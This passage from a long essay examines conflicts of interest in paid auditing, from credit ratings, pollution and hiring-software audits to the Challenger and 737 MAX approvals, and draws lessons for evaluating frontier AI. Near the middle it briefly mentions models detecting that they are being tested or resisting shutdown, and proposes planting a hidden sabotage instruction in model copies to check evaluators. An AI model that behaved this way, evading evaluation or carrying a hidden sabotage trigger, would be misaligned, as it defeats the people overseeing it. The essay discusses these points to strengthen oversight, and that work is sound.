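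A higher rating could be more accurate if S&P had been too harsh before. But in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, Mählmann (2011) found that companies that had been with an agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, yet didn't default less often. Investors seem to have partly noticed, because they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds. Buyers of an AI system would find it harder to correct for this, because they rarely know how long an evaluator has worked for a developer or how much it hopes to earn there.

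Having someone other than the rated firm pay can also just change whom the rating agency wants to please. In the draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors face rules that make it costly to hold badly rated bonds, so they have reason to want a risky, high-yielding bond to get a good grade. An AI company's customers might similarly want a favourable evaluation of a model they had already decided to buy.

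The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defended issuer-paid ratings, arguing that they give investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. The think tank pointed out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower ratings.

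This is compatible with inflated ratings. If an agency raises every grade by one step, the safest bonds still get the highest grades, but an investor who buys any bond graded A takes more risk than he thinks. Decisions about AI releases depend more on the level of risk than on the ranking. An evaluator could correctly report that one model is more dangerous than another and still be wrong about whether either has crossed the threshold for extra safeguards.

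### Accountants, consulting fees and reputation

Financial auditors are licensed, and investors can sue them. American companies choose and pay the firms that audit their books, and many used to buy consulting from the same firms. When regulators made companies disclose their audit and consulting fees in the early 2000s, researchers could check whether auditors with more consulting income were more lenient.

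DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that such a company will survive the next year is supposed to say so in the audit report, which the company dislikes. If consulting fees bought leniency, auditors who earned more of them should have given fewer warnings, but the researchers found no significant relationship. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that paid their auditors relatively more for consulting were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, and made larger discretionary accounting adjustments. The pattern of just reaching forecasts looks rather like the bunching in Gujarat, although other researchers soon disputed the result.

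Both findings may be right. If a company goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor, the omission is obvious and exposes the auditor to lawsuits. A generous accounting adjustment is harder to notice and easier to defend. An auditor might therefore be strict about warnings but lenient about adjustments. Judging whether an AI safeguard is "sufficient" seems closer to judging an adjustment.

These studies also can't show that it is harmless for clients to pay their auditors, because every company in them paid its auditor. They compare clients that bought more consulting with clients that bought less. If the ordinary audit fee already made auditors lenient, an extra consulting fee might change little.

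DeFond and his co-authors thought that auditors stayed honest because they feared lawsuits and the loss of their reputation. By this argument, an auditor who cares only about money will give an honest bad report if the future fees it would lose by doing so are less than the loss it would suffer if a false report were exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure. If the fees are $2 million and the loss from exposure is $50 million, the chance of exposure has to be above 4%.

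Before the trial in Gujarat, hardly anybody measured the pollution again, so *p* was close to zero and reputation was a poor check on auditors. Factory owners also wanted lenient auditors, so a reputation for leniency could bring in business. In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues did find some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but the colleges' readings show that this was not enough to keep auditors honest.

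Large audit firms should have more to lose, and *L* was enormous for Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting. That was less than 1% of Andersen's revenue, and losing the client would have hurt the firm far less than its collapse in 2002, after Enron's accounting fraud came to light. But losing Enron could have been a personal disaster for the partner in charge of the account. A firm's reputation therefore protects the public only if the person signing the report cares about it as much as the firm's owners do.

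Something similar may have happened at the rating agencies. After the 2008 crisis, Moody's employees testified that once the company became publicly traded, it pushed them to put revenue and market share ahead of its reputation. Duflo and colleagues judged from recent American history that reporting was not reliable without regulatory oversight, even in a market with only a few firms, where they thought auditors should have stronger reasons to protect their reputations.

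Reputation probably protects least against rare disasters. Suppose an evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model and there is a 2% chance that the error becomes public. With the invented figures above, the evaluator would profit from dishonesty. An honest but careless evaluator would have a milder version of this problem, because it would seldom learn about its mistakes.

### New York's audits of hiring software

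New York City has tried client-paid auditing on AI. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts people applying for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

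The main statistic is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 men and 100 women applying for a job. If the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. Federal guidance generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

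The employer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Under the city's rules, the auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company or in the result, but the fee and the prospect of next year's contract don't count as one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) says the rules let auditors or standards bodies decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, so neither the employer nor the auditor can usually see the inner workings or the training data.

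Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two companies lease the same software, and one gives the software's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, while the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, even though both may be rejecting applicants because of the same biased score. Nobody outside a company can easily check the weights it uses.

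### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits in late 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a careful job applicant might. After checks and follow-up emails, the researchers could confirm that 18 employers had published an audit and 13 had a notice to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

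The other 373 employers may still have complied with the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided their use fell outside the definition. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether an employer has broken the law.

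Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for a companion study in 2024 said that many of the tools on sale, and perhaps most, violated the four-fifths rule, according to Wright and colleagues. Several said that clients whose tools were covered by the law had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

The auditors' remarks come from interviews and give no exact rate, but they fit employers' incentives. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to federal regulators and any rejected applicant who wants to sue. If it publishes nothing, it risks a fine of up to about $547,500 a year, and a lawyer might reasonably advise it to take that risk. Never commissioning the audit would be safer still, and would resemble the decision by Dora, the invented reviewer, to cancel her test.

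Wright and colleagues also found one employer that had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories. The employer didn't reply when they asked why. It may have removed the audit only because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

### Audits that couldn't find the bias

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, contained in 44 reports by 11 identified auditors. In this larger collection, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit may contain dozens of ratios and is counted if just one is low, so this figure conflicts less with the earlier finding than it seems to. The figure also shows that many employers published unflattering numbers.

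The larger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. If the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women also included 50 people of unknown sex, and all 50 were in fact women, the ratio could change substantially. If the tool had rejected them all, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it had advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

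When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Many of the published ratios still can't rule out the problem the law was meant to reveal.

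The law also allows "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants for a statistically meaningful result. About 16% of the reports used it. In one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result could not show how the tool treats real people. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Anyone who approved an AI release based on tests like these would be approving it without a real examination.

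Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may then publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants, even if that employer uses a different cut-off score from the others. Readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from that employer. The nearest equivalent in frontier AI would be approving a model based on tests of another version with different safeguards, without mentioning the difference.

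One auditor marked tools as "passed" on various standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had marked a tool as "failed". Its clients may have had good tools or kept their failures private. As with the ten approvals in a row in the earlier example, we can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the auditor was lenient.

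### What the city's inspectors missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints under Local Law 144, which might have worked better with a vigilant regulator. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings.

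The department had reviewed what 32 companies had published and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The Comptroller's staff also phoned the city's 311 helpline with test questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook when judging possible violations and had not consulted the city's technology office.

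So the auditors had little to fear from the people who were supposed to read their work, much as in Gujarat before the trial. The 17 potential violations were unproven, and the Comptroller's staff could have been wrong about some of them. But they would have had to be wrong about 16 to bring the count down to one, and that many errors would be remarkable.

The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, adopt written procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DCI had a commercial reason to give this advice, because it sells these bias audits and had produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

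New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) has since called for a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, still cited the Comptroller's findings as a leading development for employers to watch. Neither document shows whether the department has become better at finding faulty audits.

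### From factory smoke to frontier models

Developers of frontier AI have much the same freedom as New York's employers. They choose their outside evaluators, agree the terms and, as at OpenAI, help decide which systems need the full procedure. The New York experience suggests asking how many evaluations a developer commissioned but never mentioned, as well as reading the ones it published. A public register that listed each evaluation before anyone knew its results would help answer that question. Reforms to make AI auditors independent raise other problems.

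Randomly assigning evaluators to AI developers would be harder than assigning auditors in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the trial and any of them could measure particles in smoke. Few organisations can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and some of those may already have worked for the developer. If only three evaluators were qualified, a lottery would stop the developer from choosing among them, but each would still know that it would probably be assigned to the same developer again soon.

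A regulator also has to be able to act on an honest report. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and the factories that reduced their pollution were those with the most reason to fear this. Outside evaluators of frontier models have no comparable power over developers. Honest evaluators might still persuade a developer's executives or warn the public, but the fall in pollution in Gujarat isn't evidence that they would.

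The greatest difference is in the measurement. The colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same standard procedures, so an auditor whose readings were repeatedly far lower had very probably misreported them. Some tests of AI models allow a similar check. An independent team could give the same saved version of a model the same hacking tasks, with the same tools and time limits, and see whether it got the same score. This would catch an evaluator who had made up the results or left out the bad ones.

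But two honest evaluators can get very different scores if they don't agree on the procedure first. Suppose a model breaks into a test network on 10% of its attempts. An evaluator who runs one attempt has a 10% chance of seeing a break-in, while one who runs ten has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one, if the attempts are independent. Both figures are correct, so a developer that preferred the lower one could get it by choosing the right evaluator, without anyone lying. Unlike smoke, a model may also detect that it is being tested.

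Other questions cannot be checked by measuring again, such as how likely it is that a model will one day resist being shut down or that a future attacker will get around its safeguards. Two experts could honestly give estimates that differ tenfold. Paying for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would not work here because nobody could tell whose estimate was accurate.

One partial substitute is a proposal by the economist David Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues mention. The person paying an inspector secretly changes something at random and sees whether the inspector reports it. Someone overseeing AI evaluators could do this by planting a fault in a copy of a model, such as a hidden instruction to sabotage certain code, and mixing that copy in with ordinary ones. Because the overseer would know about the fault, they could pay evaluators for finding it. Evaluators who kept missing planted faults would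 be poor judges of a real release, but even those who found them all might still miss a danger that nobody had thought to plant.

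## What AI practitioners say about their own responsibility

Researchers who want to know whether AI practitioners feel responsible for harm mostly ask them. They can't check the answers the way an engineering college in Gujarat could check an auditor's reading, by measuring the smoke again.

Nichol, Halley and colleagues (2022), in *Not in my AI*, interviewed 40 people in the United States who worked on machine-learning tools for health care, such as software that flags patients who may have a particular condition. Sixteen were senior managers. Each interview took an hour and covered the products, their benefits and harms, and regulation. The researchers searched the transcripts for remarks in which interviewees either took a moral interest in possible harms or played them down.

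In a later analysis, the team reported that 28 of the 40 participants (70%) said something that showed moral engagement. Most of these remarks showed only that the speaker was aware of a moral issue. In fewer of them, the speaker also accepted responsibility for the issue or described something they could do about it. One developer said that if the software wrongly flagged a patient and the treatment caused distress, the blame would be at least partly "on our shoulders". Another disapproved of certain uses of the technology but was resigned to them, because "a company's gonna do what a company's gonna do".

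The findings in the 2022 paper sound more hopeful. Almost all the remarks that showed awareness also acknowledged some responsibility, or at least that developers might cause harm. The two accounts are compatible, because a person can see that her work might hurt someone without thinking it is her job to prevent it.

The 70% figure is also rough. The interviewers never asked directly about responsibility, so some of the other 12 participants might have accepted it if asked. The researchers had contacted 76 people, and those who agreed to talk may have been unusually thoughtful. The share among all 76 would be 84% if everyone in the group of 36 who weren't interviewed would have made similar remarks, and 37% if none of them would have. The team's other publications, such as *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues,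 2023), seem to use the same 40 interviews, so they don't independently confirm the result.

### When a convenient reason is also true

Nichol and colleagues sorted the remarks that played down harm or responsibility into eight kinds, which partly overlap with Bandura's eight mechanisms. They called the remarks moral disengagement because of this resemblance to Bandura's mechanisms, and made no claim about what was happening in the speakers' minds. The table paraphrases one remark of each kind and adds a condition under which it would be a good reason.

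| What a developer argued | When it would be a good reason |
|---|---|
| Leaked financial data can do more damage than leaked health data | The comparison holds for the patients affected |
| A doctor deciding on gut feeling is scarier than a computer | The software makes fewer harmful mistakes than the doctor |
| Machine learning has had terrible uses, but it can do a lot for medicine | The benefits are likely and large enough to justify the risk |
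| Bias is probably more of a problem for other technologies | Someone has tested this product for bias |
| The clinician makes the decision | Clinicians have the time and knowledge to overrule the software |
| Harm depends on what users intend | The developer could not have foreseen or limited the misuse |
| I'm not a health economist | A health economist is doing that part of the work |
| Federal law prevents this misuse | The law covers the case and someone enforces it |

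The developer who relied on federal law had raised the concern inside the company, and colleagues had discussed it before deciding that the law dealt with it. A conscientious reviewer might do the same. Elsewhere in the interview, the developer said they probably wouldn't work there if they thought the products didn't benefit patients. Whether relying on the law was disengagement depends on how carefully the company checked it, which is unclear from the quotation.

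Interviews like these are good evidence of which reasons people find acceptable to give, but much weaker evidence of what caused a decision. A developer who says the clinician decides may have designed the product on that assumption, or may have thought of it only when the interviewer mentioned harm. Either way, if developers find the reason acceptable, someone who gives it in a release meeting probably won't face many questions about it.

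### Who can stop a project

Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* describes the doctoral research of Tricia Griffin, who asked more directly about authority. In 2022, she and her colleagues interviewed 40 developers from several countries to find out whether a developer could pause a project, or take part of a system out of use, while someone investigated a possible harm.

Of the 40 practitioners interviewed, 17 said they could stop a project themselves, 13 could only take the problem to a manager, and seven had no authority to intervene. The interviewers didn't ask the other three. By their own account, then, nearly half of those who answered could not truthfully have said "I couldn't have stopped it." The 13 could have said it truthfully, but it would have left out that they could have told someone. Seven of the 40 also described cases in which developers had halted a project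 for ethical reasons.

Many participants didn't want more power. Eighteen thought developers in their position should only be able to escalate a problem, while 16 thought they should be able to stop the work. Participants generally expected junior developers to report a fault and senior developers, or whoever had built the model, to act on it. This seems reasonable, since withdrawing a medical system can also hurt people. But halting a project two days before a launch is harder than saying in an interview that one could.

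Some developers had more influence than they realised. One described weighing a safety measure against a fairness measure and personally choosing the balance. A participant in the study by Nichol and colleagues said that a data scientist could tune a program to pay or deny more insurance claims, and that managers often didn't understand the setting. An executive who later approves such a program also approves that choice, probably without knowing that anyone made it.

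Griffin told Maastricht University that companies or their chief executives should bear legal responsibility, but that developers should still have to account for their choices. Developers may understand accountability more narrowly. *Algorithmic Accountability as a Virtue or a Mechanism?* (2025), based on interviews with 17 developers, found that those who judged actions by their consequences typically saw accountability as a way of assuring quality. When a developer with that view calls herself accountable, she might mean only that her code passed its tests.

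According to Griffin, a developer who objects to a request can quit, become a whistleblower, or quietly sabotage it, for instance by claiming that it isn't technically feasible. Sabotage may prevent harm while letting the developer keep her job. But it gives managers false information, and they may find someone else who says it can be done.

*Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that companies are wrong to let developers work without thinking about their own roles. It also examines the excuses people make when many of them contribute to one result. The article draws on existing interview studies, so it strengthens the moral argument but adds no new evidence about how developers behave.

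### Telling programmers it isn't their job

*‘It wasn’t me’* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) reports an experiment on whether telling programmers that AI bias is not their job changes how they respond to it. The researchers randomly gave 263 programmers in the United States one of two short texts about the views of leading AI experts. One text said that programmers should concentrate on technical work and leave bias to specialised teams, companies and governments. The other said that programmers shared the responsibility. Participants then rated statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups" on a seven-point scale.

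| Participants | Told it was not their responsibility | Told they shared it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.72 | 5.36 |
| More accepting of inequality between groups | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| Less accepting of it | 5.61 | 5.70 |

Nearly all the difference came from people who were more accepting of inequality. The others intended to correct bias whichever text they read.

The researchers concluded that a sense of responsibility raises programmers' intention to correct bias. But every participant read one of the two texts, with no group reading neither, so the experiment can't show whether the second text raised the intention or the first lowered it. The survey also took about five minutes, and some participants may have repeated the expert opinion they had just read. Nobody had to fix a biased system or delay a product. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about telling safety reviewers that they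 only advise, even where that is accurate.

### Leaving it to the next person

Programmers may also get this message from how their work is organised. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 engineers, researchers and managers at companies, universities and open-source projects. Many AI products combine parts from different sources. For example, a power plant's security camera might use a free pretrained model that is based on a method from an academic paper and trained further by the contractor who installs the system. Participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought that dealing with the harm was the job of someone outside their team.

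Practitioners placed responsibility differently depending on where they worked. One who built general-purpose tools compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had turned the pipe into gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from existing components said his team didn't take full responsibility for the underlying software. He expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the client who put the system into service had final responsibility. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compared such reasoning to Nike's early response to sweatshops, when the company denied responsibility for conditions in its subcontractors' factories.

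A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for the defence industry said he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects" because programme managers dealt with the users. He was also trying to get out of conversations with customers. This probably wouldn't be willful blindness in law, because he was avoiding a whole subject rather than confirmation of a particular fact he thought likely. But it could still keep him from hearing about a problem that only he knew how to fix. His company did vet its customers, though, so he may have been right that someone else was handling some of the social aspects.

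Widder and Nafus wrote that the translation engineer's remarks felt like statements of fact rather than attempts to excuse himself. He had started by apologising that his project was too simple to be of much use to them. Perhaps he was only describing who made the decisions. But if the client assumed that the engineers had dealt with bias, both sides could describe their own jobs honestly even though nobody had tested the translations. To fix this, somebody would have to assign the testing, and calling the engineer morally disengaged wouldn't do that.

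### Ethics staff without authority

Some employees can't disclaim responsibility for ethics, because their company hired them to work on it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom were doing or had done such work at technology companies. Their coworkers usually welcomed them in principle, but problems arose when their advice threatened a launch date. Product teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive, and the ethics workers generally had no power to insist. One interviewee, given the pseudonym Morgan, said that sometimes no vice-president would support delaying a product over an ethical issue.

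So the practitioners relied on persuasion. Kate rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and offered to help them make a better product instead. Bandura lists euphemism among the ways people make themselves comfortable doing harm, but Kate used it to get a safeguard adopted. James, an intern at a company that made money from users' attention, had to look for proof that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong. He also had three bosses in three months, which made it hard to learn what earlier teams had tried.

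Speaking up could be risky. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to discover a serious problem near a launch and have to blow the whistle without protection. Participants thought people from marginalised groups felt such pressures most. Outside auditors also have limited influence. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of auditors said they had made recommendations that the client didn't carry out, though each may have had only one such recommendation.

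Siva, one of the few interviewees from outside ethics work, was a director at a large technology company who oversaw automated products. He said he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team because each team had its own standards and the company reviewed its launches. He couldn't recall an ethical problem with a launch, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

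The ethics staff knew about problems but couldn't stop launches, while Siva, who had far more authority, reported none. One director can't represent his profession, and his company's reviews may have been better than its critics believed. But if concerns normally reach only people like Dave, a director could keep approving products without needing to excuse himself. The company would then need to give its ethics staff a formal part in the decision, since appealing to the director's conscience would achieve little.

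The 25 interviewees may not be typical. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with the worst stories may have been the least free to tell them, though people with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. The interviewees were also in a different position from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which doesn't have to persuade a product manager to involve it.

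More recent interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research produced similar findings. The University of Manchester's announcement *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that the engineers could identify risks and suggest safeguards but often lacked the authority or incentives to put them in place, which the researchers call "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The announcement doesn't say how many people took part or how many held each view. Ruster's literature review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists a lack of power to act among four common barriers to responsible AI work.

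Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the Manchester study, concluded that training individual engineers harder wouldn't make the difference. She may be right, but interviews alone can't establish this because they don't compare engineers with and without the training. The experiment by Román Almánzar and colleagues suggests that beliefs about responsibility can at least affect what programmers intend to do. People with authority may never use it unless they feel responsible, though feeling responsible may only add to the frustration of those who have no authority.

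### Asking the people who approve

Most participants in these studies built AI systems or advised the people who did. Some of the 16 senior managers in the health-care study may have approved products, but Nichol and colleagues didn't know whether people's roles in the company affected how they talked about responsibility. Hospital staff who adopt AI tools have a job closer to that of a release approver. *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* reports on focus groups about developing, using and integrating such tools, held with patient advocates and people with leadership experience in health AI from a medical centre in Houston. The organisers wanted to develop local guidance, not to reconstruct how somebody approved a particular product. People may also be reluctant to describe a bad approval in front of others from the same medical centre.

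A more direct study could separately interview everyone named in the approval file for one recent release, asking which dangers they had personally checked, which they had left to others, and who could have stopped the release. Suppose the tester says the committee could have stopped it, the committee says only the chief executive could, and the chief executive says he relied on the committee. The company's written procedure would show who had the authority to stop it, and the file would show what each of them knew when they signed.

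## What public inquiries found about approvals in other fields

After some disasters, governments have held public inquiries that can force people to answer questions. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 government documents. An inquiry can compare a manager's memory of what he knew with the emails he sent at the time, whereas an interviewer who relies on volunteers has only the manager's memory.

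### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the launch approval almost hour by hour.

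For each shuttle launch, NASA's contractors certified their parts in writing, project managers endorsed the certificates, and senior officials reviewed the whole launch about two weeks ahead. Since 1982 NASA had classed the booster O-rings as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after gas eroded a backup O-ring, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, then waived the constraint six times in a row. The officials above him did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The Rogers Commission found no mention of the O-ring problems in the "several inches of paper" that certified Challenger as ready.

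On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and soot had got past them. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F.

Marshall's managers objected. George Hardy said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy argued that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided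 without polling the engineers and told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. When a Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, nobody spoke.

Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove it safe. Lund agreed, and said he hadn't noticed the reversal at the time. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the commission. If the evidence left a 30% chance that the seal would fail, for example, Thiokol couldn't show either that the launch was safe or that it would fail. NASA would then wait under the usual rule, but go ahead under that evening's rule.

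The engineers who opposed launching Challenger could have made a stronger case from data they already had. The call before the launch covered only flights with O-ring damage, and one of those had launched at 75°F, so cold didn't seem to be the explanation. The Presidential Commission later included the flights without damage. O-rings had shown heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest is about 1 in 300.

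Late that night Mulloy phoned the shuttle programme manager about rough seas where the boosters would land. He didn't mention the argument about the O-rings, which he considered settled at his level. The programme manager, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objection. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer".

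### How a warning becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and Challenger seemed to be "a typical case of misconduct", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. About halfway through a year spent on some 5,000 pages of testimony, she changed her mind. She told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules". The waivers, for example, were a formal NASA procedure that she thought the commission had misread as recklessness, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

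In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because earlier ones did no visible harm. She described a cycle that NASA and Thiokol went through many times:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, such as erosion on an O-ring that the designers hadn't expected to erode at all.
2. They formally acknowledged that it might be dangerous.
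3. They reviewed the evidence. Tests showed, for instance, that an O-ring could still seal with a much larger piece missing.
4. They formally accepted the risk, and from then on they expected that amount of damage.
5. The shuttle flew and came back, and its safe return became evidence in the next review.

Each time, reviewers compared new damage with what the previous review had accepted, not with the original design. If reviewers accept damage up to 20% worse each time, after six reviews they will accept about three times the original limit, although nobody has approved more than a 20% increase. The safe returns were also weaker evidence than they seemed. Mulloy pointed out that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing rules. But even if every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be about 38%.

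Thiokol's managers were reassured by a calculation that an O-ring could tolerate losing three times as much material as in the worst case so far. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, rejected this reasoning. The designers hadn't meant the O-rings to erode, so he thought erosion was "a clue that something was wrong" and no basis for inferring safety. Once engineers stopped classifying erosion as an anomaly, they stopped logging it as one, and the system for alerting senior officials no longer picked it up.

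Vaughan's theory explains the years of reviews better than it explains the last evening. That evening, Thiokol's engineers recognised the danger, and Lund later testified that the usual burden of proof had been reversed. The theory still matters for judging approvers, because someone whose standards have drifted may not be avoiding facts or making excuses to herself. She could pass a legal test of what she knew and have a clear conscience. Requiring reviewers to compare every result with the limit they set at the start would help more than appealing to her ethics.

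### Boeing employees who certified for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The plane had new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the plane gained approval. Investigators spent 18 months on the report and reviewed about 600,000 pages of records, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*.

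The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees, called authorised representatives, confirm on its behalf that parts of a new aircraft's design meet the rules. This saves public money and uses the people who know the aircraft best. But Boeing paid and managed its representatives, and the committee concluded that this created an inherent conflict of interest.

Boeing had strong reasons to make MCAS look minor. It was competing with a new Airbus and had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. It had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if Southwest's pilots needed that training.

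The committee found several decisions that kept information from the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the result catastrophic. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some authorised representatives knew about the simulator result but didn't tell the FAA.

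In 2013 Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. An authorised representative agreed. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds and asked the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

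After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later. This decision differs from the earlier ones because FAA officials had seen an alarming estimate of the risk. They apparently judged that a warning to pilots would be enough until the fix was ready.

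*U.S. House Committee Releases Report on Boeing's 737 MAX*, published by Security Management, lists production pressure first among the report's five main themes. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure changed any particular decision. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so it isn't a cross-party finding. Its strongest evidence is Boeing's records, which show what employees knew and had not told the regulator.

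Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had followed the rules. The MAX was the twelfth version of the 737, and reviewers of a modified aircraft focus on what has changed, so they depend heavily on the manufacturer's description of the changes. OpenAI's usual exemption for compressed or fine-tuned versions of a model has a similar weakness.

### Robodebt and the advice nobody finished

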